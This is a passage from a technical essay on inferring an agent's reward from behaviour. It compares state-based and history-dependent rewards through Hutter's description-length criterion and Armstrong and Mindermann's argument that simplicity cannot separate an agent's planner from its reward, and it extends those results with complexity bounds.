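In the corridor, the current location is enough to predict the effect of every move, so the rule gives three states and the patrol reward is history-dependent. If a lamp at C shows which room the agent should check next, the state has to include the lamp, and a reward for following it is state-based. The rule also applies to the grid robot that is rewarded for continuing in the same direction. If the robot can move in any direction at any time, its previous direction does not affect where it can go, so the reward is history-dependent. If it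 has momentum, its direction of travel is part of the state, so the same reward is state-based.

The rule stops the observer from moving memory into the state just to save bits, but its result still depends on what the observer records. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, notes that classical physics is predictable from the positions and velocities of objects at one time, or from their positions at two consecutive times. If the observer has only still photographs, which show positions, the state has to include the previous photograph as well as the current one, whereas with a sensor that also measures velocity, the current reading is enough.

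More detailed observations also contain more traces of the past. A room that someone has just left may be slightly warmer, and a thermometer would make that warmth part of the state. In the limit, the state would include the agent's brain or memory chip, and any reward the agent can compute from its own memory would become state-based. The rule therefore requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, which the dynamics alone do not determine.

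### Counting the bits for states and rewards together

Hutter proposed a criterion that counts both parts. His learner records observations, actions and rewards, and looks for a map Φ that turns each history into a state. The best map has the lowest

Cost(Φ) = bits for the states given the actions + bits for the rewards given the states and actions + bits for Φ.

Having too few states makes the rewards unpredictable, so they take many bits to encode, while having too many means the transitions between states take many bits. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) uses automata as one class of maps, in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. Such an automaton stores history the same way the nodes of a reward machine do.

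Hutter illustrates the trade-off with a sequence of fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous toss plus the current one, so it depends on exactly two tosses. For 100 tosses, his formulas give these totals, leaving out the bits for Φ:

| Tosses remembered | Bits for the states | Bits for the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| 1 | 106 | 117 | 223 |
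| 2 | 128 | 28 | 156 |
| 3 | 202 | 44 | 246 |

Remembering two tosses gives the lowest total. Remembering one gives a higher total than remembering none, because the states still have to be encoded but make the rewards only partly predictable. A search that added one toss of memory at a time and stopped when the total rose would therefore miss the right answer.

The criterion does not determine whether memory belongs in the states or in the reward. Hutter remarks that the reward can depend on the current state alone without loss of generality, because an enlarged state can contain whatever else the reward depends on. Counting both parts restores the 12-bit penalty for memory, but the patrol in the corridor takes 17 bits with the memory in either place.

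Hutter acknowledged that the criterion's total is not an ordinary description length, because the learner constructs the states and they are not part of the data. He suspected that the criterion penalizes large sets of states too heavily, and proposed a second version that averages over possible state sequences and encodes only the rewards. He left open whether this version is the right criterion.

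The other difficulty is that the criterion evaluates memory by the rewards the agent actually receives. An agent that patrols perfectly gets 1 every time it enters a room and 0 every time it enters C. The current location predicts all of these rewards, so the criterion would discard the record of the last room, even though the reward depends on it. The rewards show this dependence only when the agent makes a mistake. If it repeats a room once in 100 turns, remembering the last room saves about 0.081 bits per turn on the rewards, so offsetting the 12 bits that the memory adds takes about 150 turns. An observer who encodes the agent's choices instead, as in the earlier comparison, needs about 14 turns.

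### Comparing and combining several codes

The observer can also report the ranking under several codes, which shows whether the choice of code affects it. For a strict patrol, the history-dependent reward began to rank higher at the 13th turn under the corridor code, at the 9th under the structural prior adapted from Topper and colleagues, and at the 3rd when that prior took two nodes as given. After 20 turns, all three give the same ranking. For the reward that depends on the port 10 steps ago, the formula code and the table of nodes would give different rankings until the record contained more than 22,000 informative choices.

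The observer can also combine the codes. Sterkenburg presents a standard theorem that a mixture needs at most −log₂ w bits more than any predictor to which it gives weight w. The same arithmetic applies to priors over rewards. If the observer gives a weight of 1/2 to the formula code and 1/2 to the table of nodes, every reward takes at most 1 bit more than in whichever code is shorter for it. The reward for a visit 10 steps ago then takes at most 34 bits and the reward for every second visit at most 13, so neither is practically impossible any longer.

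This guards against a notation that happens to describe the true reward badly. Including more notations adds little length, since even a notation with a weight of 1/1,000 adds only about 10 bits to a reward written in it. But 10 bits is nearly the whole penalty for the patrol's memory, so the weights can still decide a close comparison. A longer record of behavior can help only if the rewards predict different behavior; otherwise, the choice of codes and weights determines the ranking.

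## Why simplicity cannot separate an agent's planner from its reward

The codes for the corridor patrol measured only the reward, because they assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to describe both the planner and the reward, and can simplify one by complicating the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the shortest description then fails to identify the agent's reward, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

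Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example that involves memory. An agent presses one button until someone else presses a switch, then presses a second button until someone presses the switch again, and so on. Three explanations predict the same button presses. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch interferes. It may want to press the second, and the switch allows it to. Or it may be fully rational, with a reward that changes each time someone presses the switch. This last reward is history-dependent unless the state records the switch's position. The other two rewards are state-based, and the memory is in the planner.

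### Any reward is compatible with any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann start with an MDP without a reward. A reward R gives every state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. Policies are stationary and deterministic, although a footnote covers other agents by encoding the whole history in the state. The planner p can be any map from rewards to policies, however irrational. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so watching the agent longer cannot help separate p from R.

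Suppose a cat has two states, indoors and outdoors, and two actions, staying put and using the cat flap. It stays put when indoors and uses the flap when outdoors. The obvious explanation is that the cat likes being indoors and plans well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. The cat could therefore value being outdoors, or value nothing, and still behave as it does.

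Suppose each of the cat's four state-action pairs has a reward of −1, 0 or 1. There are then 3⁴ = 81 possible rewards and four policies, which makes 4⁸¹ planners. For any particular reward, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the cat's policy. An observer who considers all planners equally probable, whatever the reward, therefore learns nothing about the reward from the cat's behavior.

Most methods avoid this problem by restricting the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes both IRL and its counterpart in econometrics as assuming that people maximize expected reward. Stronger assumptions let the observer infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning and has "no regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. Under this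 assumption, the observer can generally infer only the agent's preferred action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping if the agent instead plans optimally with an entropy bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity could replace such an assumption.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

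Suppose a machine wants to help the cat and has to choose a policy on its behalf. The regret of a policy is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for the cat's real reward:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

Under the half-maximal regret bound, any policy the machine picks has, for some reward, at least half the worst regret possible for any policy and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for agents that see a possibly falsified reward signal.

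The proof compares a reward R with its negative, −R. R is the reward with the widest gap between its best return M and its worst return m, so M − m is the largest possible regret. If the machine's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the best return is −m and the policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

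For the cat, with γ = 0.9, returns range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. By the bound, every policy has a regret of at least 10 under some reward. A deterministic policy has a regret of 20 under the reward that gives −1 for everything the policy does and 1 for everything else.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result: if the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value for some reward. In its two-state example, the agent is rewarded either for being in one state or for being in the other, and the best a cautious policy can do is alternate between them.

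Neither this bound nor the first theorem depends on a measure of simplicity. They are typical "no free lunch" results, which show that inference fails without assumptions. A prior that favors simple hypotheses usually makes inference possible despite such results.

### Three degenerate pairs

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible planner-reward pairs that nobody would accept as an account of what an agent wants. The first combines the zero reward with an indifferent planner, which follows π whatever the reward. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward R_π that is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The third negates both parts of the second, combining an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward −R_π.

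For the cat, these pairs compare with the intended explanation and its opposite as follows:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best plan | 1 when indoors, 0 when outdoors | Keep the cat in |
| Follows π regardless | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for staying in or coming in, 0 otherwise | Have the cat do what it already does |
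| Anti-greedy | −1 for staying in or coming in, 0 otherwise | Put the cat out and keep it out |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst plan | −1 when indoors, 0 when outdoors | Keep the cat out |

A small code can measure the complexity of these pairs. It uses 1 bit for whether the planner seeks high or low rewards, 2 bits for the type of planner, and, if the planner follows a fixed rule, 2 more to list the cat's two actions. Another bit records whether the reward is zero everywhere. If it isn't, the code uses 5 more bits for a sign and four table entries. The indifferent planner with the zero reward then takes 6 bits, and each of the other four pairs takes 9. As a prior, this code makes the explanation that the cat wants nothing eight times more probable than the intended one, and it gives the intended explanation and its opposite the same probability.

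### Why every degenerate pair is close to the minimum

Armstrong and Mindermann's general argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with π, with a shortest program of K bits. An observer can turn this program into a program for each degenerate pair:

1. Apply p to R, which gives π.
2. For the first pair, wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach the zero reward.
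3. For the second, define R_π by checking whether an action matches π, and attach the greedy planner.
4. For the third, put a minus sign on both parts of the second.

Each step is a short piece of code that is the same for every agent. If the steps never add more than c bits in total, every degenerate pair takes at most K + c bits. It takes at least K bits, because K is the minimum for all compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the negation of any pair, add at most c bits.

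This part is a proof, but its significance depends on how large c is. Every general-purpose language has some finite c, and to call a language "reasonable" is to judge that its c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann support this judgment by noting that the greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison. They acknowledge that the result fails in contrived languages that give the intended pair a one-character program, like the language that described the patrol machine in 1 bit.

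Even a small constant can matter, because 50 extra bits make a planner-reward pair about 10¹⁵ times less probable. A referee quoted on NeurIPS's review page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) raised this problem with an earlier version. The referee asked for an upper limit on the constant, because the number of pairs within the constant of the minimum complexity grows exponentially with it, but the later version doesn't give one.

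The result also depends on using Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. Suppose an agent in a building with 1,024 rooms, each with two exits, always takes the shortest route to room 700. The intended pair needs about 10 bits to name the room and a few more to encode "plan ahead". In a code like the cat's, the indifferent planner has to list an exit for every room, which takes 1,024 bits, so the intended pair is simpler by about 1,000 bits. In a general-purpose language, the indifferent planner can replace the list with the fixed rule "follow the best plan for reaching room 700", which is only slightly longer than the intended pair. In a note on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every way of penalizing complexity in machine learning, though he considers it suggestive.

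### The opposite reward

If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Negating twice returns the original pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. This holds for every compatible pair, including the one people would endorse. It is the most troubling of the proved results because a helper that maximized −R would work directly against the agent.

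The opposite pair, in the last row of the table, is how an engineer who writes objectives as costs would describe the cat. Being outdoors has a cost of 0, being indoors has a cost of −1, and the cat minimizes its costs. This is a good description of a cat that likes being indoors. It becomes dangerous only when a helper mistakes the costs for rewards, and the helper cannot tell from the description's length which convention applies.

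The same symmetry appears in a measure of how strongly a policy pursues a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that a policy that achieves as little as possible can score as high on this measure as one that achieves as much as possible. It suggests multiplying the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random. That would separate the two versions of the cat, but only by assuming that agents tend to get what they want.

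### Whether the intended pair is more complex

The results above show that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity, but they don't show how complex the intended pair is. The intended pair is the planner and reward that people would accept as a fair account of someone's biases and preferences. If it were the simplest compatible pair, an observer might still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is markedly more complex than the minimum, and they give three informal arguments for this.

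One argument that the intended planner-reward pair is complex is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to get all such quantities right. A second argument is that judgments of rationality involve many arbitrary choices. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently, and people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their earlier selves, about which answer to a decision puzzle is rational. A particular intended pair would therefore also contain information about whoever drew the line between bias and preference. A third argument is that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

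The first argument shows that the intended pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for human behavior, which is also complex. The second argument does address this difference in complexity, but if many pairs are acceptable, their prior probabilities add up. A million acceptable pairs, each 20 bits longer than the simplest pair, would together be about as probable as that pair. The third argument is weak evidence, since people have also failed to find a short program that predicts human behavior.

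The strongest objection to the paper builds on this gap. The degenerate pairs are all constructed from the policy, so each must contain some way of generating it. Suppose the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to run their real planner on their real reward. Then every degenerate pair consists of the intended pair plus something extra, so the intended pair is the simplest and Occam's razor selects it. The paper's proofs do not rule this out.

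The objection also draws a parallel with physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this kind of explanation has degenerate rivals too. One pairs an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The other puts the whole list in the starting state and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events. If such rivals discredited simplicity for preferences, they would seem to discredit it for physics too, where most people trust it.

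*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that defends the paper, accepts that physics also has rival theories that make identical predictions, but argues that the choice between them does not matter there. In its example, invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative probability of the angel theory and general relativity, but an engineer can safely use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximized one would act very differently from a machine that maximized the other.

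This reply only partly succeeds. Scientists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that merely lists events implies absurd answers. But scientists can often test those answers by creating the other conditions. In the paper's setting, the policy already specifies what the person would do in every situation they could face, so no further behavioral experiment could separate the planner-reward pairs.

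A second reply concerns biases. From the intended pair, an observer can compute how much the person loses through poor planning in each state. Call this function B. For the first two degenerate pairs B is zero everywhere, and for the third it is the same loss at every step. Since the intended pair determines both π and B, it is at least as complex as the two together, up to a constant:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − constant, and K(π, B) ≈ K(π) + K(B | π*),

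where π* is the shortest program for π and K(B | π*) is the number of extra bits needed to obtain B from it. The conjecture is true if this last term is large. It is small if the shortest program for the behavior already works by running a planner on a reward, because an observer could then read B off the program with little extra code.

An earlier version of the paper made the size of this term a formal assumption. The NeurIPS referee called it strong and unjustified, but was convinced by the explanation in the authors' response. It remains an assumption about how people work. For a robot that runs a planning algorithm on a stored reward, the objection is probably right, and the intended pair may well be the simplest. The shortest description of a human brain is less likely to divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

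The objection also does little to rule out the opposite reward. If the intended pair is the simplest, its negation may be only a minus sign or two longer. One extra character of 8 bits makes the negated pair 256 times less probable, which is little protection against such a serious mistake. In a language that uses costs instead of rewards, the negated pair could even be the shorter one.

### Running time and separate limits

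Perhaps the fault lies in ignoring computation. The greedy planner has to evaluate R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the policy again, so the second pair seems wasteful. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include the running time t:

Kt = length of planner + length of reward + log t

KT = length of planner + length of reward + t

Neither Kt nor KT removes the problem. The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Under Kt, even the greedy pair's complexity rises by only log₂ of the number of actions, which is 1 bit for the cat and about 10 bits for an agent with 1,000 actions. Under KT the increase can be large, but the appendix describes how to avoid it if planners can read a reward's source code. A modified greedy planner checks whether the code has the form "1 if the action matches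 this policy, 0 otherwise", and if so it runs the policy once and copies the result. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would still allow a degenerate pair, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the cat could follow a fixed rule indoors, where its reward is zero, and act greedily outdoors, where it gets 1 for coming in. With more states, an observer could divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

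### Adding a requirement that the agent is effective

Readers of Armstrong's post proposed a more promising rule of looking for a simple reward that the agent is good at pursuing. The zero reward fails this test because every policy is equally good at pursuing it. The reward R_π fails because it is as complex as the policy, and the opposite reward fails because the agent performs as badly as possible on it.

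*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that makes this idea precise. A reward's score is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well on that reward as the agent's policy, minus the complexity of the reward itself. The reward with the highest score describes the agent best. In the building with 1,024 rooms, the reward for reaching room 700 would score close to 1,000 bits if the routes are irregular and the code for policies can abbreviate repetition but cannot run a planner. The degenerate rewards and the opposite reward would score about zero or less.

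With Kolmogorov complexity, however, the advantage disappears. An optimal policy can be computed by a program that combines a planning algorithm, the reward and a description of the environment. The policy's shortest program therefore can't be much longer than the reward's, beyond the length of the planning algorithm and the environment description. The measure needs a code in which planning has no short description, so its results depend heavily on how the code is restricted.

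The reader who proposed the rule noticed another weakness, which is that it tends to select simple intermediate goals. For example, someone who earns money for many different purposes is effective at earning money, and "more money" is a simpler reward than those purposes. The discussion also raises the question of how an observer would know that such assumptions are correct, or that there are enough of them.

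Another reader suggested checking candidate rewards against obvious cases. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to be stabbed, which rules out the opposite reward. Armstrong answered that excluding any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit, but many other wrong rewards are simpler than the intended one. In his view, adding enough cases to exclude them all would amount to writing the intended reward by hand. The reader replied that a single case excludes a large share of the harmful rewards, not just one. Their disagreement depends on how quickly such cases narrow the field, which neither of them measured.

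*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to assign an objective to a controller such as a thermostat. The method compares a system's output with the controller on and off. If the output is more compressible with the controller on, the controller behaves as if it were trying to make the output simple. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Ruffini specifies the form of the objective in advance instead of inferring it from all possible rewards. Ruffini also describes the result as a representation of the behavior, not a claim that the controller contains a planner.

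*Normative assumptions need not be complex* defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between compatible planner-reward pairs, such as a prior on rewards or the premise that the agent is fully rational. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. They compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the natural response of assuming a normative framework and using data only to fill in its parameters, because even the premise that human values form a utility function is a normative commitment. On that view, describing a person by a planner and a reward already assumes something that behavior cannot confirm.

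## Whether the impossibility covers the choice between state-based and history-dependent rewards

The main setting in Armstrong and Mindermann allows only stationary policies, which excludes the corridor patrol. Their footnote on other agents handles this by putting the whole history into the state. The patrolling agent's state is then a full sequence such as "A, C, B, C" instead of just "in C". A policy that depends only on this larger state can alternate between the rooms, so the theorem covers the patrol too.

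However, including every earlier location in the state makes every reward state-based. For example, a reward for entering the room not visited last then depends only on the current state. The theorem still shows that simplicity cannot separate the planner from the reward, but there is no longer a distinction between state-based and history-dependent rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result in similarly general terms.

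To compare the two kinds of reward, the observer has to keep the environment's own states, such as the three locations, and treat history as a separate input that rewards and policies can depend on. From here on, "history-dependent" means only rewards that cannot be written as state-based ones, so the two kinds do not overlap.

No published work appears to extend the theorem to this comparison. The bounds below are derived from Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions and standard theorems about Kolmogorov complexity. The answer depends on whether the observer knows the planner and, if so, whether the agent's behavior is stationary.

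### An unknown planner

An observer who doesn't know the planner can explain the patrol in at least three ways. The agent may plan well and get a reward for entering the room it did not visit last. It may like both rooms equally and break ties by a habit of alternating. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations need a record of the last room visited. The first keeps this record in the reward, which makes the reward history-dependent, while the other two keep it in the planner.

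An extension of the corridor code can measure all three. One bit specifies whether the planner optimizes and uses its habit only to break ties, or follows its habit regardless of the reward. The habit has the same format as a reward machine, except that each node specifies a turn at C instead of rewards. A one-node habit takes 2 bits, 1 for the number of nodes and 1 for the turn. A two-node habit takes 12 bits: 3 for the number of nodes, 1 for the starting node, 6 for the transitions and 2 for the turns.

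| Explanation of the patrol | Planner | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes a reward for entering the room not visited last | 3 bits | 16 bits | 19 bits |
| Likes both rooms equally and alternates out of habit | 13 bits | 4 bits | 17 bits |
| Has zero reward and alternates regardless | 13 bits | 4 bits | 17 bits |

When the code described only the reward, the patrol's memory added 12 bits. Now the history-dependent reward is only 2 bits longer, because the other explanations also have to store the last room. Even those 2 bits come from the format of the tables, since the reward machine lists a value for every node and location, while the habit lists only one turn per node. If the habit also had an entry for every location, all three explanations would take 21 bits.

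A general argument covers any computable policy π, stationary or not. Let p_π be the indifferent planner, which follows π whatever the reward. Let N be some fixed, simple history-dependent reward, such as 1 whenever the agent is in a state it has visited before and 0 otherwise. Then, for constants that do not depend on π,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c₀ for every compatible pair (p, R),

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₁,

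K(p_π, N) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

These bounds use the same short conversions as the original proof, with N as an alternative to the zero reward. The simplest pair with a state-based reward and the simplest pair with a history-dependent reward therefore differ in complexity by at most c₀ + max(c₁, c₂) bits.

The impossibility thus extends to the choice between the two kinds of reward when the planner is unknown. This argument does not depend on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended pair is complex, which is the least secure part of their case. The problem of the constants still applies, however, because a bounded difference in complexity can amount to a strong preference in a particular language.

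### An optimal planner and stationary behavior

Suppose the observer knows that the agent plans optimally and sees that its policy π is stationary. An indifferent planner is no longer an option, so the reward itself has to make π optimal. Two rewards that do this are:

- R₁ gives 0 for the action that π prescribes and −1 for any other action.
- R₂ gives 0 for the action that π prescribes, −1 for the first departure from π, and −2 for every later departure.

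An agent that follows π gets a reward of 0 at every step, and any departure makes its return negative. So π is the only optimal policy under both rewards, although R₁ is state-based and R₂ is history-dependent. For example, if π always goes to A, entering B gives a reward of −1 every time under R₁, but under R₂ it gives −1 the first time and −2 each time after that.

Penalties work better here than positive rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark that if each state has a unique optimal action, an observer could give that action any positive reward and every other action zero. This works if the positive rewards are all equal, but not in general. If the cat that stays indoors and comes in whenever it is out gets a reward of 0.01 for staying in and 100 for coming in, it does better by repeatedly going out and coming back. With penalties,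 departing from the observed behavior can never lead to anything better than 0.

R₁ and R₂ give the same kind of bound as before. An observer who has any reward that produces π can run the known planner on it to recover π, and a short program can then turn π into R₁ or R₂. With the environment given, and with new constants,

K(R) ≥ K(π) − d₀ for every reward R that produces π,

K(R₁) ≤ K(π) + d₁ and K(R₂) ≤ K(π) + d₂.

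The simplest rewards of the two kinds therefore differ by at most d₀ + max(d₁, d₂) bits. Suppose a building has 1,024 rooms with two exits each, and the agent chooses exits in an irregular pattern that takes about 1,024 bits to describe. The simplest reward of either kind also takes that many bits, to within a constant, so the complexity of the behavior cancels out when the two are compared.

R₁ and R₂ are artificial, but more natural rewards also have history-dependent twins, like the shaped reward for the agent that always goes to A. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the potential Φ can depend on all the states visited so far without changing the best actions. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, prove a more general version for episodes that end after N steps. Shaping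 then changes the return from step t onwards by

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t,

and the set of optimal policies stays the same if the expected value of this change does not depend on the action at step t. Setting the final potential to zero is enough if Φ_t does not depend on that action. If the process never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term vanishes.

The extra code has a constant length if the potential is fixed and simple, such as one that is 0 until the agent first returns to its starting state and 1 afterward. So even a state-based reward that people would accept as the agent's real one usually has a history-dependent counterpart whose code is only slightly longer.

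### From the simplest reward to the whole class

These bounds concern the simplest reward of each kind, but one class might contain many more rewards that produce π than the other. To compare the classes, we can give each reward R the prior weight 2^(−K(R)) and let M(π) be the total weight of the rewards for which the planner returns π.

The weights of all rewards add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Bédard proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) that the inequality also holds for infinitely many codewords. The planner turns each reward into exactly one policy, so the totals M(π) for all policies also add up to at most 1.

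The coding theorem then sets an upper limit on M(π). The theorem implies that an object with many long descriptions also has a short one, as *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains. Here the object is the policy, and every reward that produces it is a description.

More precisely, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes 2^(−K) as a universal distribution. Up to a constant factor, it gives every object at least as much probability as any other distribution that a program can approximate from below. A program can approximate M from below by running all possible descriptions of rewards in parallel and adding weight as it finds shorter ones. Therefore

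M(π) ≤ 2^(d₃ − K(π)).

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) generalizes the theorem to complexity given some other object, which in this case is the environment.

R₁ alone contributes a weight of at least 2^(−K(π) − d₁), and R₂ at least 2^(−K(π) − d₂). Dividing by the upper limit shows that state-based rewards make up at least 2^(−d₁ − d₃) of the total weight, and history-dependent rewards at least 2^(−d₂ − d₃). If d₂ + d₃ were 20 bits, history-dependent rewards would have at least about a millionth of the probability, however simple or complex the behavior. More demonstrations of π do not change these shares, because every reward in the sum predicts the same behavior.

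The theorem limits how strongly a language can favor state-based rewards over history-dependent ones, but it does not show that the two kinds are equally probable. A particular language may well favor state-based rewards by a few dozen bits, since R₂ needs code to remember earlier departures.

The argument relies on several conditions:

- The observer knows the environment. Otherwise the agent's beliefs about its surroundings would be another unknown.
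- Rewards have finite descriptions, and a program can compute the planner's output. Both hold for finite environments and reward machines if all the probabilities, rewards and discount factors are fractions.
- The planner breaks ties by a fixed rule. If it could break them in any way it liked, the zero reward would count towards every policy, and the totals M(π) could add up to more than 1.
- The agent can return to a state where it once departed from π and depart again. If every state has only one possible history, no reward is history-dependent in the first place.

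A similar argument applies to total prior weight when the planner is unknown, provided that the prior weights programs for planner-reward pairs by their length and the policy has a finite description.

### An optimal planner and history-dependent behavior

The impossibility does not apply when the agent plans optimally and its behavior depends on history. A policy is optimal under a state-based reward only if every action it takes has the highest long-run value available in that state. If the agent takes different actions in the same state depending on history, a state-based reward can therefore explain its behavior only by making it indifferent between those actions, as between A and B in the patrol.

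The result then depends on how the planner breaks ties. If it breaks them using only the current state, every state-based reward produces a stationary policy, and none produces the patrol. All state-based rewards then have a likelihood of zero, so a preference for them makes no difference, however strong. Shehab and colleagues use the same inference to prove that a machine needs two nodes when choices differ after two histories.

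If the planner breaks ties by alternating, even the zero reward produces the patrol, and the 4-bit state-based reward is again 12 bits simpler than the two-node machine. But the planner now contains the memory, so an observer who doesn't know whether the agent breaks ties this way again faces an unknown planner.

How much ties matter also depends on the prior. Half of the one-node rewards in the corridor code produce this tie, but it has probability zero under a continuous prior.

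### What noisy choices change

Real agents make mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes contains information that an optimal policy does not. When the planner is unknown, this information does not help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a closely related result for people choosing between pairs of options. In its model, a choice depends on the difference in reward between the options, the attention that the person pays to this difference, and a default leaning towards one option. For any candidate rewards v and attention β, the defaults

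η = ℓ − β(v_i − v_j)

reproduce the observed choices exactly, where ℓ is the logarithm of the observed odds of choosing option i over option j. The paper concludes that a Bayesian prior, a larger reward model or more data of the same kind cannot recover the reward by itself.

Applied to the corridor, the formula shows that memory can move between the planner and the reward in any proportion. Suppose the log odds of turning to A are +5 if the agent last visited B and −5 if it last visited A. With β = 5, each row of this table predicts the same choices:

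| Value of A minus value of B, after B / after A | Default leaning towards A, after B / after A | Where the memory is |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | Reward |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | +2.5 / −2.5 | Half in each |
| 0 / 0 | +5 / −5 | Planner |

With a known Boltzmann-rational planner and stationary behavior, noise in the agent's choices does distinguish R₁ from R₂. Under R₁, the agent that prefers A, again with β = 5, mistakenly enters B about once in 150 turns. Under R₂, it starts at the same rate, but after its first mistake the rate falls to about once in 22,000 turns. A long record would show whether mistakes become rarer after the first one.

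Other history-dependent rewards fit the noisy behavior exactly, however. For a planner with an entropy bonus of weight λ, Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards behind a noisy stationary policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and v can be any function on states. Each v turns out to be the agent's long-run value function under the corresponding reward. A count of unknowns gives the same picture. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers, while a policy fixes only n(k − 1), which leaves n free.

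The theorem also applies to augmented states, where v can depend on the machine's node. The reward is state-based if v has the same value for all augmented states that share a location, and history-dependent otherwise. In the corridor, v has four free values, one for each augmented state. State-based rewards require the two values at C to be equal, leaving three free values. A continuous prior over all four would therefore give state-based rewards a probability of zero, even though the behavior shows no memory.

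The bound on complexity also still holds. Given π, a short program can write down the reward with v = 0 or with a fixed v that depends on one remembered event. For the Boltzmann formula with a known β, the bound on total prior weight also holds if all rewards are fractions. The policy then corresponds to a finite table of the return lost by taking each action, and this table can replace π in the argument.

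*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to continuous states and tasks with a fixed number of steps. Behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to its values on events that have probability zero under the agent's policy. The potentials can differ from step to step, so the shaped reward can be history-dependent if the state does not include the time.

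When behavior depends on history, noise strengthens the case against state-based rewards, because a Boltzmann-rational agent does not break ties by alternating. But this assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent, and an agent whose errors tend to alternate has memory in its planner.

### What restricted codes change

The constant bounds can fail for the tables and small machines that observers use in practice.

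Suppose the planner is optimal, the behavior is stationary, and the observer uses the corridor code for an environment with m locations. A one-node reward takes m + 1 bits and a two-node machine takes 4m + 4. The history-dependent reward is therefore at least 3m + 3 bits longer, which is 12 bits for the corridor but 3,075 bits for a building with 1,024 locations. The machine may store only one fact, such as whether the agent has ever entered B. A general-purpose language could express this in a few instructions, but the table has to list what happens to the memory at every location.

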